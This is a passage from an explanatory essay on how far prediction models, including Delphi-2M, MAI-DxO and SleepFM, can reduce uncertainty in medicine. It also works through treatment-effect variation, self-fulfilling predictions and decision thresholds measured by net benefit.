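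Senn describes a real trial in which 71 patients took two doses of the same drug. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither, 14 only to the higher dose and eight only to the lower. The last group is puzzling because a drug that works at a low dose should also work at a higher one. Senn explains that response varies from one occasion to the next. But the results can't be entirely due to chance, because 49 patients had the same result both times, compared with about 36 if the two results had been unrelated. Some of those 49 may have been consistent for reasons unconnected with the drug, such as a mild illness that would have improved anyway, but it's impossible to tell without a placebo period.

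Cut-offs make the "responder" label worse. If a responder is someone with multiple sclerosis who goes a year without a relapse, a patient who relapses on day 364 is a non-responder, while one who relapses a day later is a responder. A single baseline reading can also mislead. A woman may join a trial because her blood pressure was 130/90 that day, then measure 120/80 after taking the drug, even though her usual pressure was 125/85 all along.

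*Mastering variation* (2016), an earlier paper by Senn, concludes that the widespread belief in a strong personal element in treatment response lacks sound statistical evidence. There is an indirect way to look for that element in ordinary trials. If a drug lowers everyone's blood pressure by the same amount, the spread of pressures stays as it was. If the drug's effect varies from person to person, it should usually add to the spread:

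$$\mathrm{Var}(Y(1))=\mathrm{Var}(Y(0))+\mathrm{Var}(\text{effect})+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y(0),\text{effect})$$

*Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* compared the spread of outcomes in published trials and found that in most of them it scarcely changed or even fell under treatment. It concludes that a constant effect is a reasonable assumption for most trials. However, the last term of the formula means that effects can vary without increasing the spread. If untreated pressures have a standard deviation of 10, the drug's effect has one of 5, and the two are uncorrelated, the treated group's standard deviation would be 11.2. If patients with higher pressure tend to gain more, a correlation of only −0.25 between untreated pressure and effect brings it back to 10. So the finding makes large, haphazard differences in response unlikely, but it can't rule out larger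 gains for sicker patients, a difference that doctors could use.

In *Why statistical inference from clinical trials is likely to generate false and irreproducible results*, the mathematician Hanin (2017) argues that each patient has a stable response to a drug. In his view, drugs act through biochemical systems that behave deterministically, because the random events in them are so numerous that they average out. As a test, he proposes checking whether the same dose cures a patient every time the illness returns. If it does, the response is probably deterministic. He accepts that some treatments, such as radiation, do act by chance, since a single particle may or may not pass close enough to a cell's DNA to damage it.

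Treating one patient repeatedly is a weak test of whether a drug works for her without a placebo, because some illnesses clear up by themselves. A drug that works 80% of the time will also cure five episodes in a row about a third of the time. Even if every response has a cause, a patient's response could differ from one week to the next, because it could depend on what she ate or how she slept. Patients can also benefit unequally without differing from one another. *Precision public health* (Taylor-Robinson and Kee, 2018) describes a simulation of heart disease prevention in which people had identical starting risks, but a small, unpredictable minority gained far more life than average.

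Some responses do depend on a lasting, measurable property. Senn makes an exception for cancer drugs that target a defect in the tumour, such as HER2 in breast cancer. The mechanism explains why patients should respond differently, and researchers define the subgroup in advance and test whether the drug works better in it. Senn also cites an estimate that such drugs help less than 7% of American patients with advanced cancer.

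### Predicting who gets better on antipsychotics

Psychiatry has few biological markers of this kind, so researchers hoped that machine learning would find patterns in ordinary clinical data. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with 1,513 patients. They predicted whether each patient's symptoms would be mild enough after four weeks to count as remission, based on 217 variables such as symptom scores, blood tests and whether the patient got the drug or a placebo. They used a form of regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful variables towards zero.

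The average balanced accuracy, for which 0.5 is guessing, depended entirely on where they tested the models:

| Test patients | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same patients used in training | 0.72 |
| Other patients from the same trial | 0.60 |
| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 |
| Patients from one trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 |

Only three of the 20 pairings of one trial with another did better than chance. Chekroud and colleagues suggested that the patients in the trials were too different, that the trials had not collected the right data or enough of it, or that outcomes depend too much on local circumstances. The last explanation would be the most discouraging, because no hospital could then rely on a model from elsewhere.

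Later work suggests that the main problem was the data. In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) suspected that 217 variables were too many for so few patients. They went back to the same archive and used 33 variables: the 30 items of the symptom scale, age, sex and whether the patient got the drug. When they added 184 columns of random numbers to match the original 217, average balanced accuracy for the same kind of regression fell from 0.58 to 0.54. Chekroud and colleagues' results lay within the range this experiment produced. The training and test patients now came from the same pool of trials, so differences between trials could not have caused the drop.

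With the 33 variables and a combination of five methods, Hieronymus and colleagues reached 0.60 with only 384 training patients and 0.63 with 4,384. The models reached 0.68 in three further trials that were not used to develop them. Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, had similar success with two trials of very different patients, one in long-standing schizophrenia and one in first-episode patients. Models trained on either trial predicted remission in the other with a balanced accuracy of 0.64 to 0.66.

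The models carry over, but they are not very accurate. Coutts and colleagues' predicted probabilities were typically 16 to 18 percentage points away from the observed frequencies, and accuracy differed by sex, ethnicity and drug. The models were much better at predicting how ill a patient would be after three months than how much the patient would improve. Across the two trials, their predictions had a correlation of at least 0.4 with the final symptom score but only 0.14 to 0.20 with the percentage change, so the models explained at most 4% of the variation in improvement. A model can predict the final score better without learning anything about the drug, because people who start out very ill tend to stay more ill than others.

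Predicting remission is also a different task from predicting the drug's effect. Among the patients who completed four weeks in Hieronymus and colleagues' main dataset, 36.4% of those on an antipsychotic were in remission, compared with 31.1% of those on a placebo. The comparison is rough because more people had dropped out of the placebo groups. Taken at face value, these rates mean that the drug caused between 5 and 36 of the remissions among every 100 patients taking it. A model that predicted every remission on the drug perfectly would still not show which of those patients needed it.

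### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Doctors can do harm without noticing if they mistake a forecast of the outcome for a forecast of the treatment's effect. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients on ventilators a 10% chance of survival, and their doctors withdraw treatment from all of them because they think it is hopeless. All 100 die. About ten would have lived on continued treatment, but the hospital's records show only deaths, which seem to confirm that the patients were beyond help. A new model trained on those records would put the chance of survival at zero.

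*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) works out when using an accurate prediction model to decide treatment can harm patients. In its example, a cancer centre wants to spare more dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the better outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

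A hypothetical example shows why nobody would notice. There are 100 patients of each kind, and the centre has treated all of them until now.

| | Slow-growing | Fast-growing | Survivors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survive six months, everyone treated | 60% | 40% | 100 | 0.60 |
| Survive six months, only slow-growing tumours treated | 60% | 20% | 80 | 0.71 |

The model correctly predicted 60% for the first group and 40% for the second. With a decision threshold of 50%, the centre stops treating the second group, and 20 more people die. The gap between the groups widens, so the model ranks patients better than before, and monitoring its AUROC would show an improvement.

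Using a model well can lower its AUROC. Consider 200 untreated people, 100 with a 25% risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 5% risk. If doctors give the high-risk group a drug that lowers its risk to 20%, five people avoid a heart attack, but the AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.67. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC might stop using it.

Calibration is no more reliable a guide. In both examples the model's probabilities stop matching what happens, in one because patients died who could have lived, and in the other because patients stayed well. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has made no difference to outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. The proofs assume that the model adds one yes-or-no fact and that the earlier policy was to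 treat everybody or nobody. The warning applies more widely, because doctors already use such scores. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

A randomised trial of the model's use can show whether it does more good than harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising caregivers to have the model or not, then comparing how their patients fare. A before-and-after comparison is weaker because other changes in care could explain the difference. In the radiotherapy example, the trial would show that about 50% of patients survive six months under doctors without the model and 40% under doctors with it, a harm that the AUROC did not show.

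The trial would not identify the people harmed. Among the 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 would survive with radiotherapy and 20 without it, so between 20 and 40 of them would survive only if treated. If radiotherapy never shortens a life, the number is exactly 20, but no one could tell which 20 patients they are.

Doctors would do better to start with models that estimate each patient's outcome under each available treatment, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. Fitted to a randomised trial of radiotherapy, such a model would estimate survival at 60% with or without treatment for slow-growing tumours, and at 40% with treatment and 20% without it for fast-growing ones. The centre could then have halved the number of people it treated without losing any of the 100 survivors.

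## What larger models and new measurements have added

Even the best-designed model can use only the information it receives. Optimists about AI in medicine think doctors leave a great deal of information unused because nobody collects it or knows how to read it. If they are right, much of the uncertainty doctors now face could be removed.

### Information that nobody has read

*The Potential of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Reducing Uncertainty in Medicine* (Alli, Hossain and colleagues, 2024) gives a cautious version of this view. It describes an 85-year-old woman with a headache and a throbbing artery at her temple, whose blood tests show no inflammation. One emergency doctor might give her steroids for giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries, while another might think the disease unlikely. Part of the doubt comes from the doctors, who tolerate risk differently and have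 no agreed definition of the disease. Alli and colleagues expect AI to reduce uncertainty that comes from missing information, limited skill and personal bias. They cite triage software that was 27% more accurate than the average nurse, and suggest that patients may tell a program things they would hide from a doctor.

Alli and colleagues think AI can reduce two other kinds of uncertainty but never eliminate them. One comes from applying group statistics to one person. About 14% of smokers develop lung cancer by the age of 80, but a doctor can't tell from that figure whether a particular smoker will. The other arises because every model of a disease simplifies it. They also count measurement error as irreducible, but doctors can often reduce it by measuring again, as with blood pressure, so a more optimistic view than theirs would be reasonable.

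The cardiologist Eric Topol does claim more. In the 2019 book *Deep Medicine*, Topol wrote that AI could make medicine more human by taking over clerical work so that doctors have time for their patients. That should also reduce uncertainty by giving doctors time to take a careful history. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) adds that medical images contain far more information than doctors can see. A radiologist usually looks at a chest X-ray to answer one question, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. Models can also use the X-ray to detect diabetes and osteoporosis, estimate how strongly the heart pumps and predict the risk of clogged arteries over the next ten years. They can get similar information from retinal photographs and ordinary heart tracings. The breathless 79-year-old woman would probably have a chest X-ray and a heart tracing anyway, so a model could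 help her doctor judge, without any further test, whether her heart was failing.

The hidden information in medical images is the strongest part of the optimists' case because hospitals already take these images. Doctors' error rate on an X-ray could be far above the irreducible minimum without their realising it. But some of the hidden information is redundant. For example, a model that estimates blood pressure from a retinal image adds little to a cuff reading. Topol accepts that researchers still have to validate many of these findings before doctors can use them.

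Topol's larger hope is prevention. Cancer, cardiovascular disease and neurodegenerative disease typically develop for about two decades before they cause symptoms, which leaves a long time to detect them. Topol wants to do this by combining each person's "full stack" of data, including records, scans, genome, blood proteins and readings from wearable sensors. Topol and the investor Kai-Fu Lee have also imagined a database of billions of people in which a doctor could look up a patient's closest matches and see what happened to them.

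Such a database would soon run into the reference class problem. With a billion people, it could match patients on only about ten more yes-or-no facts than a register of a million could before the matches ran out, and a genome alone contains millions of facts. The database would therefore have to match people on the facts that matter, and prediction models are built to identify those facts.

Trials with real patients provide evidence that some of doctors' uncertainty can be reduced using information they already have. Topol describes a randomised trial at 15 clinics in Nairobi, covering nearly 40,000 visits, in which clinicians with an AI tool made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. The Swedish mammography trial supports the same conclusion. Both trials tested whether AI helps with decisions doctors make today, a much easier task than predicting illness decades ahead.

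### One model for a thousand diseases

Delphi-2M attempts that harder task. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues built it by adapting GPT-2, an early language model, and describe it in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025). A language model learns to continue a text by predicting the next fragment of a word from the earlier ones. Delphi-2M treats a medical history as a text in which each "word" is a diagnosis and the patient's age when it first appeared. Its vocabulary covers 1,256 diagnoses and death, and it also takes into account the patient's sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking.

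The researchers changed GPT-2 to use a person's age at each event instead of a word's position in a sentence, and to predict when the next event will happen as well as what it will be. Healthy people can go decades without a diagnosis, so they also inserted "no event" entries at random, about one every five years. These let the model update its predictions as a person ages.

For each person, Delphi-2M estimates a rate λ for every possible event. The chance that event j comes next is its share of the total:

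$$P(\text{next event is } j)=\frac{\lambda_j}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

Suppose a woman's estimated rates are 0.06 a year for high blood pressure, 0.04 for arthritis and 0.20 for everything else. Her total is 0.30, so her next diagnosis should come after about 3.3 years on average, with a 20% chance that it will be high blood pressure. The chance that she gets high blood pressure within a year is 1 − e^(−0.06), or about 6%. The model can simulate the rest of her life by drawing an event and a waiting time at random from these rates, adding the event to her history and repeating.

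Shmatko and colleagues trained the model on 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and checked it on another 100,639. They compared people of the same sex and similar age, so the model could not score well just by predicting more illness in older people. The AUROC averaged 0.76 across diagnoses and was above 0.5 for 97% of them.

| Test | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Next diagnosis, British participants not used in training | 0.76 |
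| Diagnosis at least ten years after the prediction | 0.70 |
| Later year, British participants | 0.69 |
| Later year, 1.93 million Danes | 0.67 |

For the two "later year" tests, the researchers stopped each person's history at a set date, skipped a year, and predicted diagnoses in the year after that. They did not retrain the model for Denmark, and the Danish registers had no information on weight, smoking or drinking, so a drop of only 0.02 is a good result.

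Performance varied widely by disease. For asthma and arthritis, the model's predictions stayed close to the average for a person's age and sex, while for septicaemia they differed greatly from person to person. The model predicted death with an AUROC of 0.97, but this score is for predicting the next event in a record, which often follows closely from an illness already recorded. In one example, a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer raised a person's predicted death rate almost ten thousandfold. Before that diagnosis, a series of digestive diseases had raised the person's predicted rate of pancreatic cancer 19-fold. If 1 in 2,000 people of that age get the disease each year, a 19-fold increase is still an annual risk of only about 1%.

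Delphi-2M predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as well as the scores doctors routinely use, and it predicted death better than two standard indices. Across 410 diagnoses, it generally did better than a machine-learning system that uses 67 biological measurements. For diabetes, however, it did worse than a single blood test, HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent weeks. High blood sugar defines diabetes, and a record of past illnesses is a poor substitute for measuring it.

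One model can therefore replace many separate scores and cover diseases that have no score. It can also forecast illness across a population. Shmatko and colleagues simulated the lives of about 63,600 people from the age of 60, and the simulated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones. A health service could use such forecasts to plan how many clinics it will need.

The simulations were much less accurate for individuals. In the first year, about 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for simulations based on age and sex alone. After 20 years, fewer than 14% were correct. Even the best possible model would make some of these errors. If a woman's true risk of a disease is 20%, a perfect simulation would give her the disease one time in five, and when it did, the diagnosis would be correct only one time in five. The researchers say that chance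 strongly influences the predictions, which are compatible with a range of outcomes for any one person.

A bigger network would not have helped much. The best models for this dataset had around two million parameters (adjustable weights), which is tiny by the standards of language models. Accuracy improved with data from more patients, but adding parameters stopped helping at a point set by the amount of data.

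Delphi-2M also learned some patterns that came from record-keeping. Researchers did not have every type of record for every participant. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the model predicted rates about ten times higher in people who already had another hospital record. Some of those people were probably frailer, but others may have had higher predicted rates only because researchers had access to their hospital files. UK Biobank volunteers are also wealthier and better educated than the average British person, and all of them had to survive long enough to join, which distorts the model's estimates of death rates.

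Later work shows that a model can have a high AUROC and still predict poorly for individuals. *Marrying Generative Model of Healthcare Events with Digital Twin of Social Determinants* (2026) reports that a rival to Delphi, tested on UK Biobank data, had an AUROC above 0.9 for the next disease but an F1 score of only 18% to 20%. The F1 score combines the share of a model's predictions that are right with the share of real cases it finds. When a disease is rare, AUROC can be high while F1 is low. If 10 of 10,000 people will get a disease, and a model flags 9 of them along with 5% of everyone else, its AUROC is about 0.92, but fewer than 2 in 100 of the people it flags will get the disease.

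### A better model or better data

In *A Health Trajectory Model with Language-Informed Data Assimilation*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured separately how much a new model and fuller records improved predictions of death in hospital. Their model, HealthArc, keeps a running estimate of a patient's condition. It predicts each new entry in the record, then uses the difference between the prediction and the actual entry to correct its estimate. A language model turns each entry into numbers, so HealthArc can use any test or recorded nursing assessment without a fixed list of variables.

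The researchers used two large collections of hospital records, MIMIC-IV and eICU. They first gave HealthArc the same variables as earlier models, then the patients' full structured records. They measured its performance with a concordance score, which works like an AUROC but accounts for how soon patients die.

| | Best earlier model | HealthArc, same variables | HealthArc, full records |
|---|---|---|---|
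| MIMIC-IV | 0.808 | 0.814 | 0.859 |
| eICU | 0.657 | 0.747 | 0.783 |

In MIMIC-IV, the new model added only 0.006, while the fuller records added 0.045. The old variables were therefore close to the limit of what they could predict, but more information about the same patients still improved prediction. In eICU, the new model added 0.090 and the fuller records added 0.036. The earlier models had fallen well short of what the same variables allowed, so their weak results there were not evidence of irreducible uncertainty.

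The fuller records may also include some of the doctors' judgement. Zhou and colleagues point out that whether doctors order a test, and how soon they repeat it, can help predict what will happen to the patient. A model that learns from such decisions may be basing its predictions partly on the doctors' worry as well as on the patient's condition.

*Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026) also compared old and new information, this time for predicting particular diseases. It compared a baseline model that used only age, sex and body mass index (BMI) with a large model of human physiology and with another model that used all of the large model's variables. Higher scores are better.

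| | Age, sex and BMI | Comparison model, all variables | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.744 | 0.833 | 0.834 |
| Chronic ischaemic heart disease | 0.717 | 0.744 | 0.746 |
| Crohn's disease | 0.536 | 0.675 | 0.620 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.763 | 0.770 | 0.752 |

The extra measurements clearly improved prediction of kidney disease and, to a lesser extent, heart disease. The large model added almost no further improvement, and for Crohn's disease it did worse than the comparison model. For Parkinson's disease, neither the extra measurements nor the large model made much difference. These results are consistent with Chowdhury and colleagues' argument that better models can approach a fixed limit but only new measurements can raise it. The size of that increase depends heavily on the disease.

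Sleep recordings are a more unusual source of data. Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, trained a model called SleepFM on 585,000 hours of recordings from about 65,000 people, covering brain activity, heartbeat, muscle activity and breathing. From one night's recording, the model predicted 130 of 1,041 conditions with a concordance of at least 0.75. Its concordance was 0.85 for dementia, 0.84 for death and 0.80 for heart failure.

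These figures overstate how well sleep recordings predict disease. SleepFM also uses each person's age and sex, and the patients at its main clinic ranged from 1 to 100 years old. Age alone is enough to predict that a 75-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to develop dementia. The recordings contribute only the improvement over a model that already uses age and sex. The fairest evidence that they carry real information is that combining all the types of signal worked better than using any one of them.

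New measurements seem to help most when they show the damage that causes the outcome. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, can cause sudden death. According to the review *From Molecules to Machines*, Lai and colleagues developed a model that combines patients' records with ultrasound reports and a type of heart MRI that can show features of the tissue. The model had an AUROC of 0.89 in the original patients and 0.81 in patients from elsewhere, and it substantially outperformed the calculators in clinical guidelines. The review describes the tissue images as a key reason for the improvement.

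### Language models on hard cases

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO could decide what information to collect, as well as interpret it. The study converted 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The system started with two or three sentences about a patient and could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model held the full case file and released a finding only when the system asked for it. A third judged whether the final diagnosis was close enough to the published one for the patient to get the right treatment.

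MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. A language model without the panel investigated a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, a question about hand sanitiser and a blood test to confirm the answer led to the right diagnosis for $795.

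| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 generalist physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, low budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians attempted only the 56 most recent cases, but the system did at least as well on those as on the rest. The physicians also couldn't search the internet, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist, as doctors normally can. The gap of 60 percentage points therefore exaggerates the system's advantage over a hospital, though probably not over a generalist working alone. Models newer than o3 would presumably do better still.

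The test is good evidence that much diagnostic uncertainty comes from limits on what one person can know and think to ask. Models that ordered few tests got 30% to 50% of cases right, while those that ordered many got 70% to 79%. Even for models trained on much of the medical literature, most of the improvement came with gathering more information about the patient.

But the journal chose these cases because they had an answer. Suppose 100 patients arrive with puzzling symptoms and doctors eventually confirm a diagnosis for 60. A journal can publish only those 60. A system that is right about 85% of them has correctly diagnosed 51 patients. Its accuracy among all 100 could be anywhere from 51%, if it is wrong about the other 40, to 91%, if it is right about all 40. Testing the system on more published cases can't narrow this range, because those 40 patients have no confirmed diagnosis to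 check against. Some may have a disease that nobody has described, and others a borderline condition that no test could settle.

The simulation also removes a source of confusion that doctors face in practice, where test results often point away from the correct diagnosis. When the system ordered a test that the original doctors had not done, the language model holding the case file generated a plausible result consistent with the rest of the case. Because that model had the correct diagnosis, its invented results should seldom point away from it.

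None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds serious disease in people who don't have it. They say they don't know whether its advantage extends to everyday illness. Topol, who is generally enthusiastic about AI, also thinks language models are not yet ready for broad medical use.

### Tenfold better sensors, three to five more days

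Both optimists and sceptics compare medicine with weather forecasting. Seed Healthcare's *AI in Medicine* reports that Topol has held up GraphCast, an AI model that forecasts the weather very well, as an example for disease forecasting. Rosenthal and Sabuncu (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine*, draw the opposite lesson, writing that even the best weather models can't reliably predict high-impact events more than two weeks ahead. According to Zhang and colleagues (2019), whom they cite, sensors would need about ten times finer resolution to extend forecasts by three to five days.

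The reason is that small errors grow, as with the imagined process in the body whose forecast error doubled every day. Suppose a forecast starts with an error ε that grows at a constant rate g, and stops being useful when the error reaches E. Then it is useful for a time

$$T=\frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{E}{\varepsilon}$$

Dividing ε by 10 adds (ln 10)/g to T, however good the sensors already are. If this increase is three to five days, errors double roughly every 0.9 to 1.5 days.

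Rosenthal and Sabuncu also think that in medicine only new measurements can move the limit, and that the returns may diminish. They give the example of more powerful MRI scanners, which would probably improve diagnosis at great expense. They advise readers to be more sceptical the better a model's results look, because researchers may have simplified the task or accidentally given the model information that a doctor would not have.

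Medicine is probably most like weather when a patient's condition changes quickly, as in intensive care. HealthArc has to update its estimate with every new reading because an hour-old estimate for a very sick patient may already be wrong. For such patients, more frequent and precise measurements may extend a forecast only a little further ahead.

Delphi-2M's average AUROC for predicting disease fell only from 0.76 to 0.70 over ten years, whereas a weather forecast becomes useless within weeks. Its predictions were never very precise, but they lose accuracy slowly because they rely on things that change slowly, such as whether someone smokes or already has diabetes, rather than on the body's state from day to day. In this respect the model is more like a climate forecast, which can predict that January will be colder than July without predicting whether it will snow on the 14th.

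Weather forecasters, unlike doctors, also know the physical laws that govern what they predict, and they can check their forecasts against the same atmosphere every day. Medical researchers have to learn most of the rules from past patients, and each patient's death gives them only one outcome to learn from. More patients and better models can therefore still improve medical forecasts even where the measurements stay the same, as the eICU results show.

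A new medical test may also reveal something that no one was measuring before, whereas a finer weather sensor only measures familiar quantities, such as temperature and wind, more precisely. The gene test for abacavir reactions, for instance, detected something that a routine blood count does not measure. A blood test for a protein called p-tau217 can now detect the risk of Alzheimer's disease many years before symptoms begin, because the disease is already under way. Rosenthal and Sabuncu themselves recommend measurements of this kind, such as genetic profiles of the different cells within a tumour.

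The formula for weather therefore can't predict how far the next medical test will extend a forecast. One good test might add a decade if the disease has already started, but even a perfect scan can't detect a disease that depends on a mutation that hasn't happened yet.

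## What a model can deliver when uncertainty remains

Doctors often have to choose a treatment before anyone can know whether the patient has a disease or will get it. A prediction model can improve those choices even if it is wrong about many individual patients, provided its probabilities are calibrated and the doctor knows how high a probability justifies acting.

### How high a probability justifies treatment

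In the 1970s the physicians Pauker and Kassirer proposed a way to find the decision threshold, which *The threshold model revisited* sets out. Suppose that treating a patient who has the disease makes that patient better off by an amount B, and that treating one who doesn't have it does harm H. If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings an expected gain of pB and an expected loss of (1 − p)H. The gain is at least as large as the loss when

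$$pB\ge(1-p)H,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p\ge\frac{H}{H+B}$$

The fraction on the right is the decision threshold, t. If leaving the disease untreated is four times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, t is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

The formula can also be used to work out how someone weighs the two harms from the risk at which they would act. According to *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20% must regard a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, gynaecologists whose threshold for referral is a 10% risk of ovarian cancer regard a missed cancer as nine times as harmful as an unnecessary referral.

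Thresholds vary with the disease. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very likely because it can kill quickly, whereas they want to be almost certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy. Thresholds also vary between patients. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a doctor whose risk threshold for biopsy is lower for a man with school-age children than for an older man who dislikes invasive procedures.

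The risk threshold for treatment also depends on how well the treatment works. In another of their examples, a preventive drug gives 1% of the people who take it a side effect as bad as a heart attack. If it prevents one heart attack in ten, only people with a heart attack risk above 10% benefit on balance. If it prevents two in ten, the threshold falls to 5%. This assumes that the drug prevents the same share of heart attacks at every level of risk. When a treatment works better for some patients than others, like the radiotherapy that did most for patients with fast-growing tumours, a threshold based on risk alone can exclude people the treatment would help.

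A probability can guide these choices well even when it can't show what will happen to each patient. Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 men a 15% risk of aggressive prostate cancer. About 15 of them have it, but nobody can tell which, so about one biopsy in seven would find it. A man who would accept ten biopsies to find one such cancer should have his, while a man who would accept only five should decline. If all 100 men would accept ten and had biopsies, about 85 would find no aggressive cancer, but their decisions would still have been reasonable.

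In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a doctor who suspects melanoma because it is the most likely diagnosis, and later learns that the patient had psoriasis. They argue that accuracy in hindsight is a poor measure of a decision because it ignores what the doctor could have known at the time and treats all errors as equally harmful.

### Adding up benefits and harms

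To judge a model by its decisions, add up the gains and losses over all n patients. Each true positive (an ill patient whom doctors treat) gains B, and each false positive (a healthy patient whom they treat) loses H. Dividing the total by n and by B gives the net benefit. Since t = H/(H + B), the ratio H/B equals t/(1 − t), so

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{n}-\frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

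Vickers, who introduced net benefit with Elkin in 2006, compares it to the profit of an importer who earns in dollars and pays in euros, with t/(1 − t) as the exchange rate. Net benefit is measured in true positives, so a value of 0.07 is as good as finding seven ill patients per 100 assessed and treating no healthy ones.

In the 1,000-patient example, 800 patients have a 10% risk and 200 have a 60% risk. At a 20% threshold, t/(1 − t) is 0.25, so an unnecessary treatment counts a quarter as much as a case found. If doctors treat only the 200 high-risk patients, they treat 120 who are ill and 80 who aren't, for a net benefit of 0.12 − 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.10. Treating everyone gives 0.20 − 0.80 × 0.25 = 0, and treating no one also gives 0. Using the model still leads to the wrong decision for 160 patients, the 80 treated unnecessarily and the 80 ill patients left untreated, but its net benefit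 is the same as treating 100 ill patients and no one else.

The same calculation shows when more information is worth having. A scan splits the 200 high-risk patients into 100 at 90% risk and 100 at 30%, and a blood test splits the other 800 into 400 at 5% and 400 at 15%.

| Decision threshold | Treat everyone | Records only | Records and scan | Records and blood test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.133 |
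| 20% | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 50% | −0.600 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.040 |

At a 20% treatment threshold, the scan changes no decisions, even though it lowers the minimum achievable squared error. Doctors would treat both the patients at 90% and those at 30%, just as they treated all 200 before the scan. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* therefore recommends judging models by net benefit instead of squared error.

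At a 50% threshold, the same scan doubles the net benefit. Doctors stop treating the 100 patients with a 30% chance of being ill, which spares 70 healthy people treatment but leaves 30 ill people untreated. Both errors count equally at this threshold, so the net gain is 40 patients per 1,000. The blood test helps only people whose threshold is between 5% and 15%.

Ehrmann, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Making machine learning matter to clinicians*, propose measuring how much a model reduces uncertainty compared with doctors working alone. They use entropy, which is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The scan cuts the average entropy for the 200 high-risk patients by about 30%, whatever the threshold. Ehrmann and colleagues intend this measure only as an early filter and give net benefit more weight. They concede that a model with low entropy may be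 "confidently wrong", and that a good screening model may raise uncertainty by flagging disease in people doctors had thought were safe.

All these figures assume that the probabilities are right. Vickers and colleagues point out that if a model ranked men well but gave probabilities ten times too low, a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would be told it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy he needed. Correcting badly scaled probabilities can therefore help patients without any new measurement. *Explainable, modality-adaptive radiomics for MGMT methylation prediction in high-grade glioma* used brain scans to predict a chemical change in a tumour gene. At a threshold of 57.5%, rescaling the model's probabilities raised its net benefit from 0.143 to 0.264. Compared with treating everyone, the model avoided 13.6 unnecessary interventions per 100 patients after rescaling, up from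 4.5 before.

### When another test is worth its cost

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added two more thresholds. Below the testing threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat, because even a positive result would leave the probability of disease too low to justify treatment. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing, because even a negative result would leave that probability high enough to justify treatment.

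*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that the decision threshold and the accuracy of a test determine the range of prior risk in which the test can change a decision. A hypothetical test from Vickers and colleagues is positive in 40% of men with aggressive prostate cancer and 10% of men without it. A positive result therefore multiplies a man's odds of aggressive cancer by 4, and a negative result multiplies them by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. If the threshold for biopsy is a 10% risk, or odds of 1 to 9, a positive result can lift a man to the threshold only if his odds were at least 1 to 36 beforehand, a risk of about 2.7%. A negative result can bring him below it only if his odds were under 1 to 6, a risk of about 14.3%. The test can't change the decision for anyone outside that range.

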